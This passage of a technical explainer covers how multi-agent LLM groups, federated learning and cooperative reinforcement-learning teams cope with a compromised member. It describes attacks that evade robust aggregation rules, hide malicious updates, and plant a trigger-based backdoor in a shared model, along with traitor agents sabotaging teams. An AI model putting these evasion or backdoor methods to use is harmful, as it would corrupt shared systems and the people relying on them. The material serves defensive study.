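The filter, set to remove six numbers from each end, also raised success from 60% to 100% in groups without an attacker. Some of its benefit therefore comes from making the honest agents' task easier, since they choose among a few similar numbers instead of a long, scattered list.

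These results are less certain than they look. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72%, and 30 in 30 with one as low as about 89%. The attackers also pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter is designed to remove their numbers. A more adaptable attacker can do more damage. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one insider cut agreement among three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents from 46% to 14%, and that trimming raised it only to 23%.

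On a sparser network, the filter made little difference. Anand and Pappas checked that this network met the theoretical condition for up to four attackers, and within that limit the agents agreed most of the time even without the filter. Anand and Pappas suggest that the network's many links gave the honest majority enough protection. This explanation doesn't fit well with the results for the fully linked group, which has even more links but failed more often without the filter.

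### Why the theorem still holds

These failures do not contradict the theorem behind n ≥ 3f + 1, which guarantees only that some procedure for reaching agreement exists when the group is large enough. Anand and Pappas told their agents to move towards the bulk of the other numbers but let them decide how to do so. In the proof, an honest agent that misapplies the procedure counts as faulty. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes such members, which respond on time, send everyone the same message and obey the protocol's formal rules, but endorse an invalid step because they reason badly. If five of the 15 agents make such errors, the group may exceed its limit even without an attacker.

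The filter's success against more than seven attackers does not contradict the theorem either. Above that limit, a capable enough attacker can defeat any procedure, but the attackers in this test were not that capable.

Even with the filter, the group has no proof of agreement. The proof for trimming requires each member to average the remaining values, and here the model chose the next number. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how far such choices can be from averaging. Eight small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, each stated how likely they considered a claim, read another agent's estimate and then revised their own. An averaging agent that starts at 0.6 and reads 0.8 ends up somewhere between the two. The models often landed outside that range, and sometimes moved away from the other agent's estimate. If a revision can fall outside the range of visible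 values by up to δ, the most that anyone can guarantee about the gap D between the two most distant members is

$$D_{t+1}\le D_t+2\delta,$$

so the gap may grow instead of halving. Ordinary code could restore the guarantee by doing the averaging as well. The model would then supply only its initial estimate, which is probably the better design whenever the decision is a number.

### When the task needs every member

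The agreement that theory allows is among the honest members only. Some tasks also need the compromised member's cooperation, and then no number of honest members is enough. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied a game of this kind with four agents, each on a different model. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcasts one word and then hunts either stag or hare. Hunting hare always earns 3 points. Hunting stag earns 10 points if all four agents do it and nothing otherwise. In some games, El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare.

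The rules guaranteed that the group would never succeed with this member, so the honest agents' reactions are the more useful result. In the first round, 98% of them hunted stag. This fell to 43% after the first betrayal, but over the whole game half of their choices were still stag, and each time they gave up the 3 points they could have had for a hare. Agents on Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually stopped hunting stag for good and averaged 2.42 points a round. Those on Qwen and Llama models mostly kept trying and averaged 0.45. In further four-player games, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stopped for good after a betrayal, and GPT-4o often hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. The agents often identified the liar in their written reasoning, but they had no way to exclude it from the game.

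Cooperation also broke down in a group without a liar. El Mir and colleagues arranged four honest agents in a ring, where each saw only its two neighbours' words. All four hunted stag in only 5% of rounds when they knew about this restriction, but in every round when the researchers hid the same words without telling them. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents became wary of players they could not see. However, the disclosure may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also asked the informed agents to consider whether it was safe to cooperate, and left the number of players out of the other prompt.

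### Stronger models, but no attackers

Newer models agree far more often than older ones when no agent works against the group. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) asked networks of 36 agents to settle on red or blue. No agent earned anything unless all 36 agreed, but half stood to earn more from red and half from blue. Groups of ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 games. Across six older open models, groups agreed in 2 of 1,080 games under the same conditions.

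The stronger model could still fail to reach agreement on some networks. When Jones and colleagues divided the agents into nine tightly linked groups of four, with few links between groups, ChatGPT never reached agreement without messages, but it reached agreement in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could write to each other. Agents that follow their neighbours' majority can settle into blocks that each have a single colour, much like the two linked triangles in the previous section.

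Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families on a staffing problem in which each of four agents held one private fact. When the agents shared their reasoning, 220 of 240 groups ended with an accurate median estimate and with all members' estimates close together. When they exchanged only numbers, 8 of 240 did. In a harder task with a duplicated contract and a cancelled one, 92 of 240 groups that shared their reasoning met both criteria. Another 72 had an accurate median, but their members still disagreed. Gao never asked the agents to agree. For a team that needs only a good estimate, the median would have been enough in those 72 cases.

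Neither study included a compromised member. Tests that did include one have mostly used older or smaller models. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, for example, one hostile insider lowered the agreement rate of three honest GPT-4o agents from 95% to between 83% and 86%. There appears to be no published test of whether groups of the strongest current models still agree when one member works against them, and their success among honest teammates does not reliably predict the result. Jones and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's results partly to its readiness to drop its own preference and follow the majority. A liar could exploit that readiness by faking a majority.

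## How can shared training survive one participant's false updates?

The server that combines the participants' updates can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of any single update, such as a median. This prevents the worst damage, but some error remains when honest participants hold different kinds of data.

In federated learning, many participants train one model while keeping their own data. They send numbers, which ordinary code combines. Suppose ten companies want a shared model that flags wrong invoices, but none will show its invoices to the others. A round of training has four steps:

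1. A server sends all ten companies the model's current parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
2. Each company runs the model on its own invoices and computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that shows how fast the model's error would grow if that parameter increased.
3. The companies send their gradients to the server.
4. The server combines them into one list and moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction.

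Companies may also take several steps of their own and report the total change. Either way, what they send is called an update.

Proofs in this field usually assume that the central server is honest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, note that replication can protect the server but does not suit the training. If every participant repeated every computation, they would all need the same data, and dividing the work would be pointless. If they voted on an update without repeating the computation, they could not check that anyone had computed it from real data.

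Most systems average participants' updates. If nine companies send 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −59, the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5, so the parameter moves five times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. To make n updates average U, an attacker sends nU minus the sum of the others, here 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59. One attacker can therefore move the mean to any value, so its breakdown point, the share of corrupted inputs it can tolerate, is zero. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the same attack works on any average with fixed non-zero weights, so giving more weight to companies with more data does not help.

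The median of the same ten numbers is 1, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, as in approximate agreement. The attacker has a small effect when the honest values differ. If the nine honest companies send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, their average is 1, and adding the attacker's −59 lowers both the median and the trimmed mean to 0.95.

### Medians, trimming and Krum

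A model has many parameters, and the simplest approach is to treat each one separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse the median and the trimmed mean used this way. The trimmed mean requires an upper bound on the fraction of attackers, and its proof assumes that extreme honest gradients are very rare. The median needs no such bound and makes a milder assumption about extremes. If n participants each hold s examples from the same source and f of them lie, the trimmed mean's error is, apart from constants and logarithms,

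$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}.$$

The first term is the error the attackers cause, and the second is ordinary sampling error. With one attacker among ten participants, they are 0.1/√s and 0.32/√s, so both shrink as the participants gather more data. Yin and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on these two terms in general. The median adds a third term, 1/s, which matters when each participant has few examples.

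In another experiment, 40 machines trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits. Two of them had reversed labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). Plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the bad machines, but only 76.8% with them. With the bad machines included, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

Other rules treat each update as a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so a distant update pulls on it harder. Every update pulls equally hard on the geometric median, however far away it is, and false updates from fewer than half of the participants cannot drag it arbitrarily far.

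Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian ruler who attacked the Byzantine Empire, selects one of the updates:

1. For each update, measure the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

Each update's score must ignore the most distant updates, because otherwise two attackers could cooperate. One would send an update so remote that it moved the centre of the whole group, and the other would send an update at that centre and get the best score.

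In an example with five participants, one of them an attacker, Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to the two nearest other updates. The honest updates are A = (1, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (2, 1) and D = (3, 2), with a mean of (2, 0.75), and the attacker sends (−10, 8). B is at squared distance 1 from both A and C, so it scores 2. A and C score 3, D scores 7, and the attacker scores 378. Krum returns B because it has the lowest score. The table compares this result with those of the other rules, and shows what happens when the attacker sends (1.5, −0.5) instead.

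| Rule | Result, remote attacker | Distance from honest mean | Result, nearby attacker | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−0.4, 2.2) | 2.80 | (1.9, 0.5) | 0.27 |
| Median of each coordinate | (2, 1) | 0.25 | (2, 0) | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean of each coordinate | (1.67, 1) | 0.42 | (1.83, 0.33) | 0.45 |
| Geometric median | (2, 1) | 0.25 | (1.83, 0.17) | 0.60 |
| Krum | (2, 0) | 0.75 | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.35 |

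Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f the number of attackers, so one attacker requires at least five participants. The proof also requires honest updates to be fairly accurate. With ten participants and one attacker, their typical error must be less than about 21% of the true gradient's length. Computing each gradient from more examples reduces this error, but the condition becomes harder to meet late in training, when the true gradient shrinks.

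### Attackers that look honest

The nearby attacker in the table scores 1, lower than any honest participant, so Krum selects its update as the result. Every robust rule gives a result further from the honest mean than the plain mean does, because these rules protect against updates that stand out, and the attacker's update is too close to the honest ones to stand out.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which compromised participants estimate how much honest updates vary and shift their own by an amount within that variation. They repeat the shift every round, so small errors add up. In tests reported in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), four attackers among 17 participants used an optimised version of this attack against the aggregation rule Krum. The resulting model identified 10.2% of handwritten digits correctly, about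 the same as guessing.

Malicious updates are easier to hide in a large model. Suppose the model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently by 0.001 in each. An honest update then typically lies at distance √(10⁶ × 0.001²) = 1 from the true mean. An attacker's update can lie at the same distance while differing from the mean in just 100 parameters, by 0.1 each, which is a hundred times the normal variation. Krum measures only total distance, so it scores this update about the same as an honest one.

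Taking the median of each parameter separately would catch that attack, but it may miss a shift of 0.001 in every parameter, which also adds up to a distance of 1. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of rules that treat each parameter separately grows with the square root of the number of parameters unless the data satisfy stronger assumptions. More elaborate estimators avoid this growth.

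An honest participant's update can look false when its data is unusual. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases. A participant's gradient is roughly an average of one gradient per label, weighted by how common each label is in its data. The per-label gradients can point in quite different directions, so a specialised hospital's update may be an outlier even though it contains information that the shared model lacks.

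A rule for filtering out false updates can discard an honest outlier and keep the attacker's update. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, construct such a case for Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours instead of choosing one. Eight honest participants send 0, a ninth sends −1, and the attacker sends 0.99. Multi-Krum is set to keep nine updates, and it drops the −1 because the attacker's update is slightly closer to the zeros. It returns 0.11, while the honest mean is −0.11. A plain mean of all ten updates would have been almost exactly 0, half as far off.

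### Momentum, buckets and mixing

One defence is to reduce the random variation in honest updates, so that false updates are easier to detect. With momentum, each participant sends a running average of its gradients, typically nine-tenths of the previous average plus a tenth of the new gradient. If the noise is independent from round to round, this reduces its standard deviation to about 23% of the original. Averaging does not remove a steady bias, as Coder 2's time estimates showed, so a bias of half a standard deviation, which is inconspicuous in a single round, becomes 2.2 standard deviations of the reduced noise. Other methods track each participant's past gradients for the same reason. Neither approach removes lasting differences between honest participants, such as those of a specialised hospital whose data differ from the others' in every round.

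Bucketing also reduces these differences. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. With ten updates in pairs, each average contains half as much random variation, but one attacker contaminates one value in five instead of one in ten. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that pairing can lower a rule's breakdown point from 50% to 25%. The random division can also turn out badly in a given round.

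Nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including the update itself, and then applies a robust rule such as the median. Suppose five honest participants send 0, four send 1, and the attacker also sends 0. The median is 0, but the honest mean is 0.44. After mixing, each 0 becomes 0.33 and each 1 becomes 0.44. The median is then 0.33, three-quarters closer to the honest mean.

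Allouah and colleagues tested both methods with 17 participants, four of them compromised. The digits each participant held differed widely, and all participants used momentum. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each combination's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
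| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Median of each parameter | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean of each parameter | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Mixing did not always help. Against the *A Little Is Enough* attack, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. Even with mixing, the worst-case accuracy loss was still at least 19 points. These figures are based on the best accuracy reached during training.

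Erbani and colleagues reduce the differences between participants' gradients by having each participant weight its examples so that its gradient looks as if its labels had the same mix as everyone else's. The server must announce a target mix before training, and the method addresses only differences in labels. Weighting also cannot supply examples of a disease that a hospital has never seen.

### The error that no rule removes

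Allouah and colleagues proposed a common measure for these rules. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f participants,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where x̄_S is the group's mean. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The condition must hold for every group of that size because the server does not know which one is honest. A smaller κ is better, but no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for one attacker in ten.

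Whether training succeeds also depends on how much the honest gradients differ. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), two numbers, G and B, describe this:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i-\bar{g}\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\bar{g}\|^2.$$

Here H is the set of honest participants, gᵢ is participant i's gradient, and ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients. G covers differences that remain when the mean gradient is zero, and B covers differences that grow with the mean gradient. For example, if two honest companies have gradients θ and 0 for a parameter with value θ, their mean is θ/2 and their variance is θ²/4, so G = 0 and B² = 1.

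Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Attackers must make up less than half of the participants if B = 0, and less than a third if B² = 1. Training can tolerate one attacker in ten only if B² is below 8.

The proof is structured like the argument about three generals. Suppose company 1's data pull a parameter towards some value z, company 10's data pull it equally hard towards 0, and the other eight companies' data pull it weakly towards 0. The best value for the honest companies is between 0 and z if company 10 is lying, and 0 if company 1 is lying. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it gives the same answer and must be wrong in at least one. The weaker the eight companies' pull, the further apart the two right answers can be. B limits how weak their pull can be, but once attackers reach the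 breakdown point, this limit no longer prevents an arbitrarily large error.

Below the breakdown point, an error remains that more rounds of training cannot remove. When training ends, the squared length of the honest average gradient, which would ideally be zero, can be at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

If one participant in ten is an attacker, this is 0.03G² when B = 0 and 0.25G² when B² = 7, and it grows without limit as B² approaches 8. It does not shrink just because participants collect more data of the same unusual kind, unlike the error in Yin and colleagues' setting.

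Practical rules have weaker guarantees than this limit allows. Allouah and colleagues' proof for gradient descent with a robust rule requires κB² < 1. The table covers one attacker in ten, using formulas from Bareilles and colleagues for the two versions of Krum and from Wang and colleagues for the other rules. Centred clipping, also in the table, repeatedly moves an estimate towards the updates but limits the pull of any update beyond a set distance from the estimate.

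| Rule | Proven upper bound on κ | Largest B² covered |
|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable rule | 0.125 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Centred clipping | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping nine updates | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Median of each parameter, geometric median | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 0.15 |

A rule may do better in practice than its bound suggests. Bareilles and colleagues, who first proved that Multi-Krum is robust, show that its true κ here lies between 0.5 and 2.6.

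With f attackers among n participants, mixing changes the bound from κ to 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). For the median, mixing lowers the bound from 4.5 to 2.3 with one attacker in 20, but with one in ten the bound is 5.4, slightly worse than without mixing. Four attackers in 17 is a larger share still, so the proof doesn't explain the gains measured there.

Training has also failed in experiments with well under 50% of participants compromised. Allouah and colleagues gave each participant images of a single digit and combined mixing with each of four robust rules. Training failed to converge under all four rules once more than a quarter of the participants were compromised.

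More data can sometimes raise the limit. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows that in linear regression the term corresponding to B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each participant uses per round. The proof assumes that the inputs have the same spread everywhere. More data does not remove real differences between the relationships in the participants' data, or the error those differences cause.

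### When the plain mean does better

An attacker that can only change the labels in its data, and must then compute its update honestly, cannot send an arbitrary value such as −59. If its update is a distance A from the honest mean, one attacker among ten participants moves the plain mean by A/10. A robust rule guarantees an error of at most √κ × G, where G² is the variance of the honest updates. For the trimmed mean this bound is 0.92G, so the plain mean has the better guarantee whenever A is less than about nine times G. For example, when five honest participants sent 0 and four sent 1, an attacker that also sent 0 moved the plain mean by only 0.04, while the median was off by 0.44.

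Yin and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment with reversed labels. They had divided the images at random, so the honest participants' data were similar and G was probably small compared with A. In the *Fixing by Mixing* tests, where participants held very different digits, label-flipping reduced Krum to 13% accuracy and the trimmed mean to 37%, although the geometric median reached 94%. A designer who can be sure that attackers control only labels, for instance because the training software is protected, should therefore test the plain mean too. Without that protection, the plain mean is unsafe because one participant can send anything.

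### Learned weights, privacy and speed

The server can learn how much weight to give each participant instead of applying a fixed rule. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with two exchanges per round. The server first collects gradients and builds a trial model using the current weights. The participants then report their losses (errors) and gradients on this model, and the server shifts weight towards those whose updates reduce the total weighted loss. The weights must sum to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a set number may be above zero. With ten participants, a cap of 1/9 and nine non-zero weights would exclude one participant and weight the rest equally. A higher cap would allow the remaining participants to have different weights.

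In a test on handwritten digits with 40% of participants compromised, the attackers' weights stayed low while honest participants' weights settled at stable values. Parsa and colleagues also report that the method is more accurate than competing methods for the same number of exchanges. But the cap is important because attackers can lie about their losses as well as their gradients. The objective also gives more weight to participants whose data are easy to fit, so an honest hospital with difficult cases could lose influence.

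Privacy makes the problem harder. Updates can reveal information about the data behind them, and a common defence is to add random noise so that the published model would look much the same if any one participant's data were replaced. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove that the remaining error, again measured by the squared gradient, is at least of the order of

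$$\frac{f}{n}G^2+\Big(1+\frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2},$$

where d is the number of parameters, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stricter privacy. The first term comes from the attackers and the second from privacy. One attacker in ten makes the second term about 36% larger than it would be with ten honest participants. If the group grows from ten to 100 and a tenth are still attackers, the privacy term becomes 100 times smaller, but the attackers' term stays the same. Xiang and colleagues reach the best possible order of error for one class of problems by using momentum twice. Participants smooth their own gradients, and the server blends each update with the previous combined result, which reduces the effect of any one participant.

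Speeding up training can also reduce the share of attackers it tolerates. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) treats the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a bounded error, which allows existing optimisation methods to be adapted. With ordinary gradient descent, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the condition number c, a measure of how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. With the paper's accelerated method, it grows only with the square root of c. In the worst case, however, the tolerable share of attackers falls from about 1/c to 1/c^1.5. Ignoring constants, the ordinary method tolerates one attacker in every ten participants up to c = 10, but the accelerated method does so only up to about c = 4.6.

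### Why a hidden backdoor can survive

All these guarantees concern the honest participants' average loss or its gradient. A backdoor is a change that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the tenth company wants the shared model to approve any invoice that carries a certain reference code. If no honest company has invoices with that code, a model with the backdoor can have exactly the same average loss for the honest companies as a model without it, so the guarantees don't rule out the backdoor.

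Even if one honest invoice in 10,000 contained the code and the model got all of these wrong, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Honest training may not repair the damage either, because gradients computed on invoices without the code provide little information about how the model should treat invoices with it.

The attacker still has to get its change past the aggregation rule, but it can spread the change over many rounds or concentrate it in a few parameters, as in the example with a million parameters. It may not need much poisoned data. Bareilles and colleagues cite research on attacks against large language models that need only a nearly constant number of poisoned samples. The guarantees don't establish how often a backdoor would get past each rule, so experiments would have to measure that. A good score on ordinary invoices is no evidence that the shared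 model has no backdoor.

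## How can agents trained to cooperate cope with a hostile teammate?

Agents can learn how much to rely on a teammate by observing its behaviour. In tests with one hostile member, teams that did this scored close to the best result possible under attack. However, the proof behind the method applies only in the long run, and agents cannot learn that a member is hostile while it behaves well and waits to attack.

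In federated learning, a compromised participant can only send numbers, which the server can trim or discard. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, members also take actions, and filtering cannot undo an action that a member has already taken.

### How training together creates reliance

Agents in a cooperative team share one reward, and each learns a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what it has seen so far. The agents often train together in a simulator, where they can share information, and later act separately, each with only a partial view. In QMIX, a widely used method of this kind, each agent has a network that estimates the value of its possible actions, and another network combines these estimates into one for the team.

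For each agent in training, its teammates are part of the environment. Suppose two robots learn to carry a table, and robot B always slows down before a corner. Robot A earns more reward by turning as soon as B slows. The pair gets faster, but A never learns what to do when B slows for another reason, because B never does so in training. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes the same problem in robot swarms, where the robots learn to rely too heavily on one another because they all cooperate perfectly in the simulator.

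The value estimates have a similar weakness. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) points out that these estimates are based on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, so they become inaccurate when one does not.

Lin and colleagues attacked a QMIX team in StarCraft II, a battle game that researchers use as a benchmark. The team had two "Stalker" units and three "Zealot" units, and the attacker could change only what one Stalker observed. The researchers first trained a policy to find that Stalker's most harmful action at each moment, then altered some of the 96 numbers in the Stalker's observation until its own network chose that action. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

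They also controlled the Stalker directly, for 500 games per method:

| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rated lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions did almost as much damage as trained sabotage. The trained saboteur usually ran away, hid until its team was nearly beaten, and then walked into the enemy, so the other four units had to fight without it. Lin and colleagues give no score for four healthy units alone, so it is unclear how much of the collapse came from misled teammates rather than the missing unit. Later experimenters gave the team an extra unit to make up for the compromised one.

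Attacks have become more effective since then. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on one Stalker's observations, on the same map and against the same kind of team. It reduced reward and win rate more than several earlier attacks did.

### Three ways to treat a doubtful partner

Suppose an agent can work alone for a payoff of 4, or rely on a partner. Relying on the partner yields 10 if it is honest and −10 if it is hostile. If the partner is hostile with probability p, relying on it yields 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p on average, which is more than 4 when p is below 0.3.

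Worst-case training prepares an agent for the most harmful thing its teammates could do. M3DDPG, an early method of this kind, trains each agent as if all the others deviated together, within a small limit, in the most harmful direction. An agent that took this approach to its extreme would always work alone here, even if its partner was almost certainly honest. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, consider such training too cautious because an attacker is unlikely to control every teammate.

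One approach is to assume that each agent is randomly assigned a type, honest or hostile, at the start of each episode (one run of the task). Agents do not know their teammates' types. Under an *ex ante* policy, an agent uses only the probabilities from before the episode. For example, if the probability that its partner is hostile is 0.2 and relying on the partner has an expected payoff of 6, the agent relies on it throughout, whatever the partner does. Under an *ex interim* policy, the agent updates the probability as evidence comes in.

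Suppose 90% of hostile partners and 10% of honest ones commit a certain suspicious act. After the agent sees it, Bayes' rule gives

$$p=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.69.$$

Relying on the partner is now worth about −3.8, so the agent works alone. If the partner behaves normally instead, p falls to about 0.03. A suspicious act followed by a normal one returns p to exactly 0.2, so an honest partner can recover from a single mistake.

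The table shows the average payoff of one decision, taken after the agent has watched its partner once.

| Policy | Honest partner | Hostile partner | Average when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case: always work alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Ex ante*: always rely | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| *Ex interim*: rely unless the act was suspicious | 9.4 | 2.6 | 8.04 |
| Partner's type known in advance | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |

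The advantage of watching depends on the 90% figure, which the hostile partner controls. If the hostile partner behaves exactly like an honest one while the agent watches, the third policy earns −8.6 against it and 5.8 on average, slightly less than always relying on the partner would earn. An agent therefore needs both Bayes' rule and a good model of how a clever enemy would behave.

Li, Guo and colleagues define the two policies as solutions to

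$$\text{ex ante: }\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big],\qquad \text{ex interim: }\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Here θ lists every agent's type, π is the honest agents' policy and π̂ the hostile one, V is the expected future reward from state s, and H is what an agent has seen and done so far. Both definitions assume that a hostile agent acts to minimize V. They differ only in whether the probabilities depend on H.

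### Training the belief, and what the proofs cover

To apply Bayes' rule exactly, an agent would need to know how each teammate chooses its actions. Li, Guo and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the types from the agent's history. This works in a simulator because the trainers assign the types and can supply the correct answers during training.

The attacker and defenders train together but on two timescales. The attacker learns quickly and the defenders slowly, so the attacker stays close to the most harmful response to the current defenders. Without this difference in speed, the defenders could end up prepared only for a weak attacker. Raising the attacker's learning rate could make its training unstable, so the researchers instead let it learn in every round and the defenders only in every fifth or tenth.

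Both kinds of solution provably exist when the game is finite, although the agents may have to randomise their actions. Two-timescale training provably reaches an *ex interim* solution with probability 1 if a stable solution exists, training visits every situation infinitely often, and the learning steps shrink over time. The experiments used fixed learning rates, so the convergence proof does not strictly cover the teams tested.

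The *ex interim* policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the *ex ante* policy only as time goes to infinity. The guarantee holds whichever agent is hostile and however harmfully it acts. This is because an agent's belief settles on the true types as evidence accumulates, provided the agent initially gave each possibility some probability.

This proof does not guarantee the team any protection early on, when the belief may still be wrong. The early steps also count most in training. With the discount factor of 0.95 used for StarCraft, a reward 50 steps away counts only 8% as much as an immediate one. In the billing team, a hijacked coder could leak customers' card numbers in its first hour, before the others had any evidence against it.

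### Results in three games

Li, Guo and colleagues tested their method in three games:

- In a matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds. They score by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. With a hostile partner, an agent does best to choose at random, which wins about half the rounds.
- In a foraging game, four agents with different skill levels collect food on a 12-by-12 grid, and some food requires several agents to work together.
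- In StarCraft, four soldiers fight three, but one of the four may be a traitor.

After training, the researchers froze each team and trained a new attacker to control one of its members, repeating this for every member. In all three games, the belief-based teams scored close to the maximum possible under attack and did about as well as teams that knew the true types. Without an attacker, they did about as well as ordinary teams. The researchers also tested random teammates, noisy observations and attackers trained against other methods. Averaged over all these threats, the belief-based teams beat the others by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

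In recordings of the StarCraft battles, traitors exploited their teammates' habits. In teams trained with M3DDPG or the undefended method it builds on, a traitor walked away and two soldiers followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies. In an *ex ante* team, the traitor advanced as if to help. Two wounded soldiers fell back to let it take over, and the enemy killed a third soldier. The belief-based team kept concentrating its fire and moved healthy soldiers in front of wounded ones.

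These tests closely matched the training. Each episode had at most one attacker, which stayed the same throughout, and half of the training episodes had none. In a team of four, each member was therefore hostile in one in eight training episodes, probably far more often than in most real teams. Li, Guo and colleagues leave teams with several attackers or intermittent attackers to future work.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* takes nearly the opposite approach and trains without any attackers. It changes the reward at each step from r to

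$$r-\lambda I(h;a),$$

where I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, a measure of how much their actions depend on what they have seen. The penalty discourages agents from reacting to teammates unless the reaction pays off. A small λ improved robustness, but above 0.0005 the agents ignored too much and performed badly even without an attacker.

In six StarCraft tasks, teams trained with this method withstood a compromised teammate better than teams trained with several worst-case methods. In a test where ten real robots had to gather despite hostile behaviour, robots trained with it earned 14.29% more reward than those using the best alternative tested. Training took only 3% to 17% longer than training an undefended team.

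One approach teaches agents to study their teammates' past behaviour, and the other teaches them to react to it less. Both may improve on ordinary training, where agents react strongly to teammates without ever having seen a hostile one. The 2023 comparison did not include the belief-based method, so it does not show which approach works better.

### Robustness to one disturbance says little about another

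The largest study in this field, by Li and colleagues, separates robustness from resilience. They used three common algorithms to train teams on 18 tasks, which involved controlling robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and the voltage in power grids. They produced 34 variants by changing one training setting at a time, and trained each variant on every task with five random seeds. They then scored every team in 27 conditions: undisturbed, during each of 13 disturbances, and while recovering from each. In total, they ran 82,620 experiments on 3,060 trained teams.

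Of the thirteen disturbances, six affected what agents observed, six affected how they acted, and one changed the environment, for example by altering an object's mass. The observation and action disturbances were random, chosen to do the most immediate harm, or learned by an attacker, and each affected either all agents mildly or one agent more strongly.

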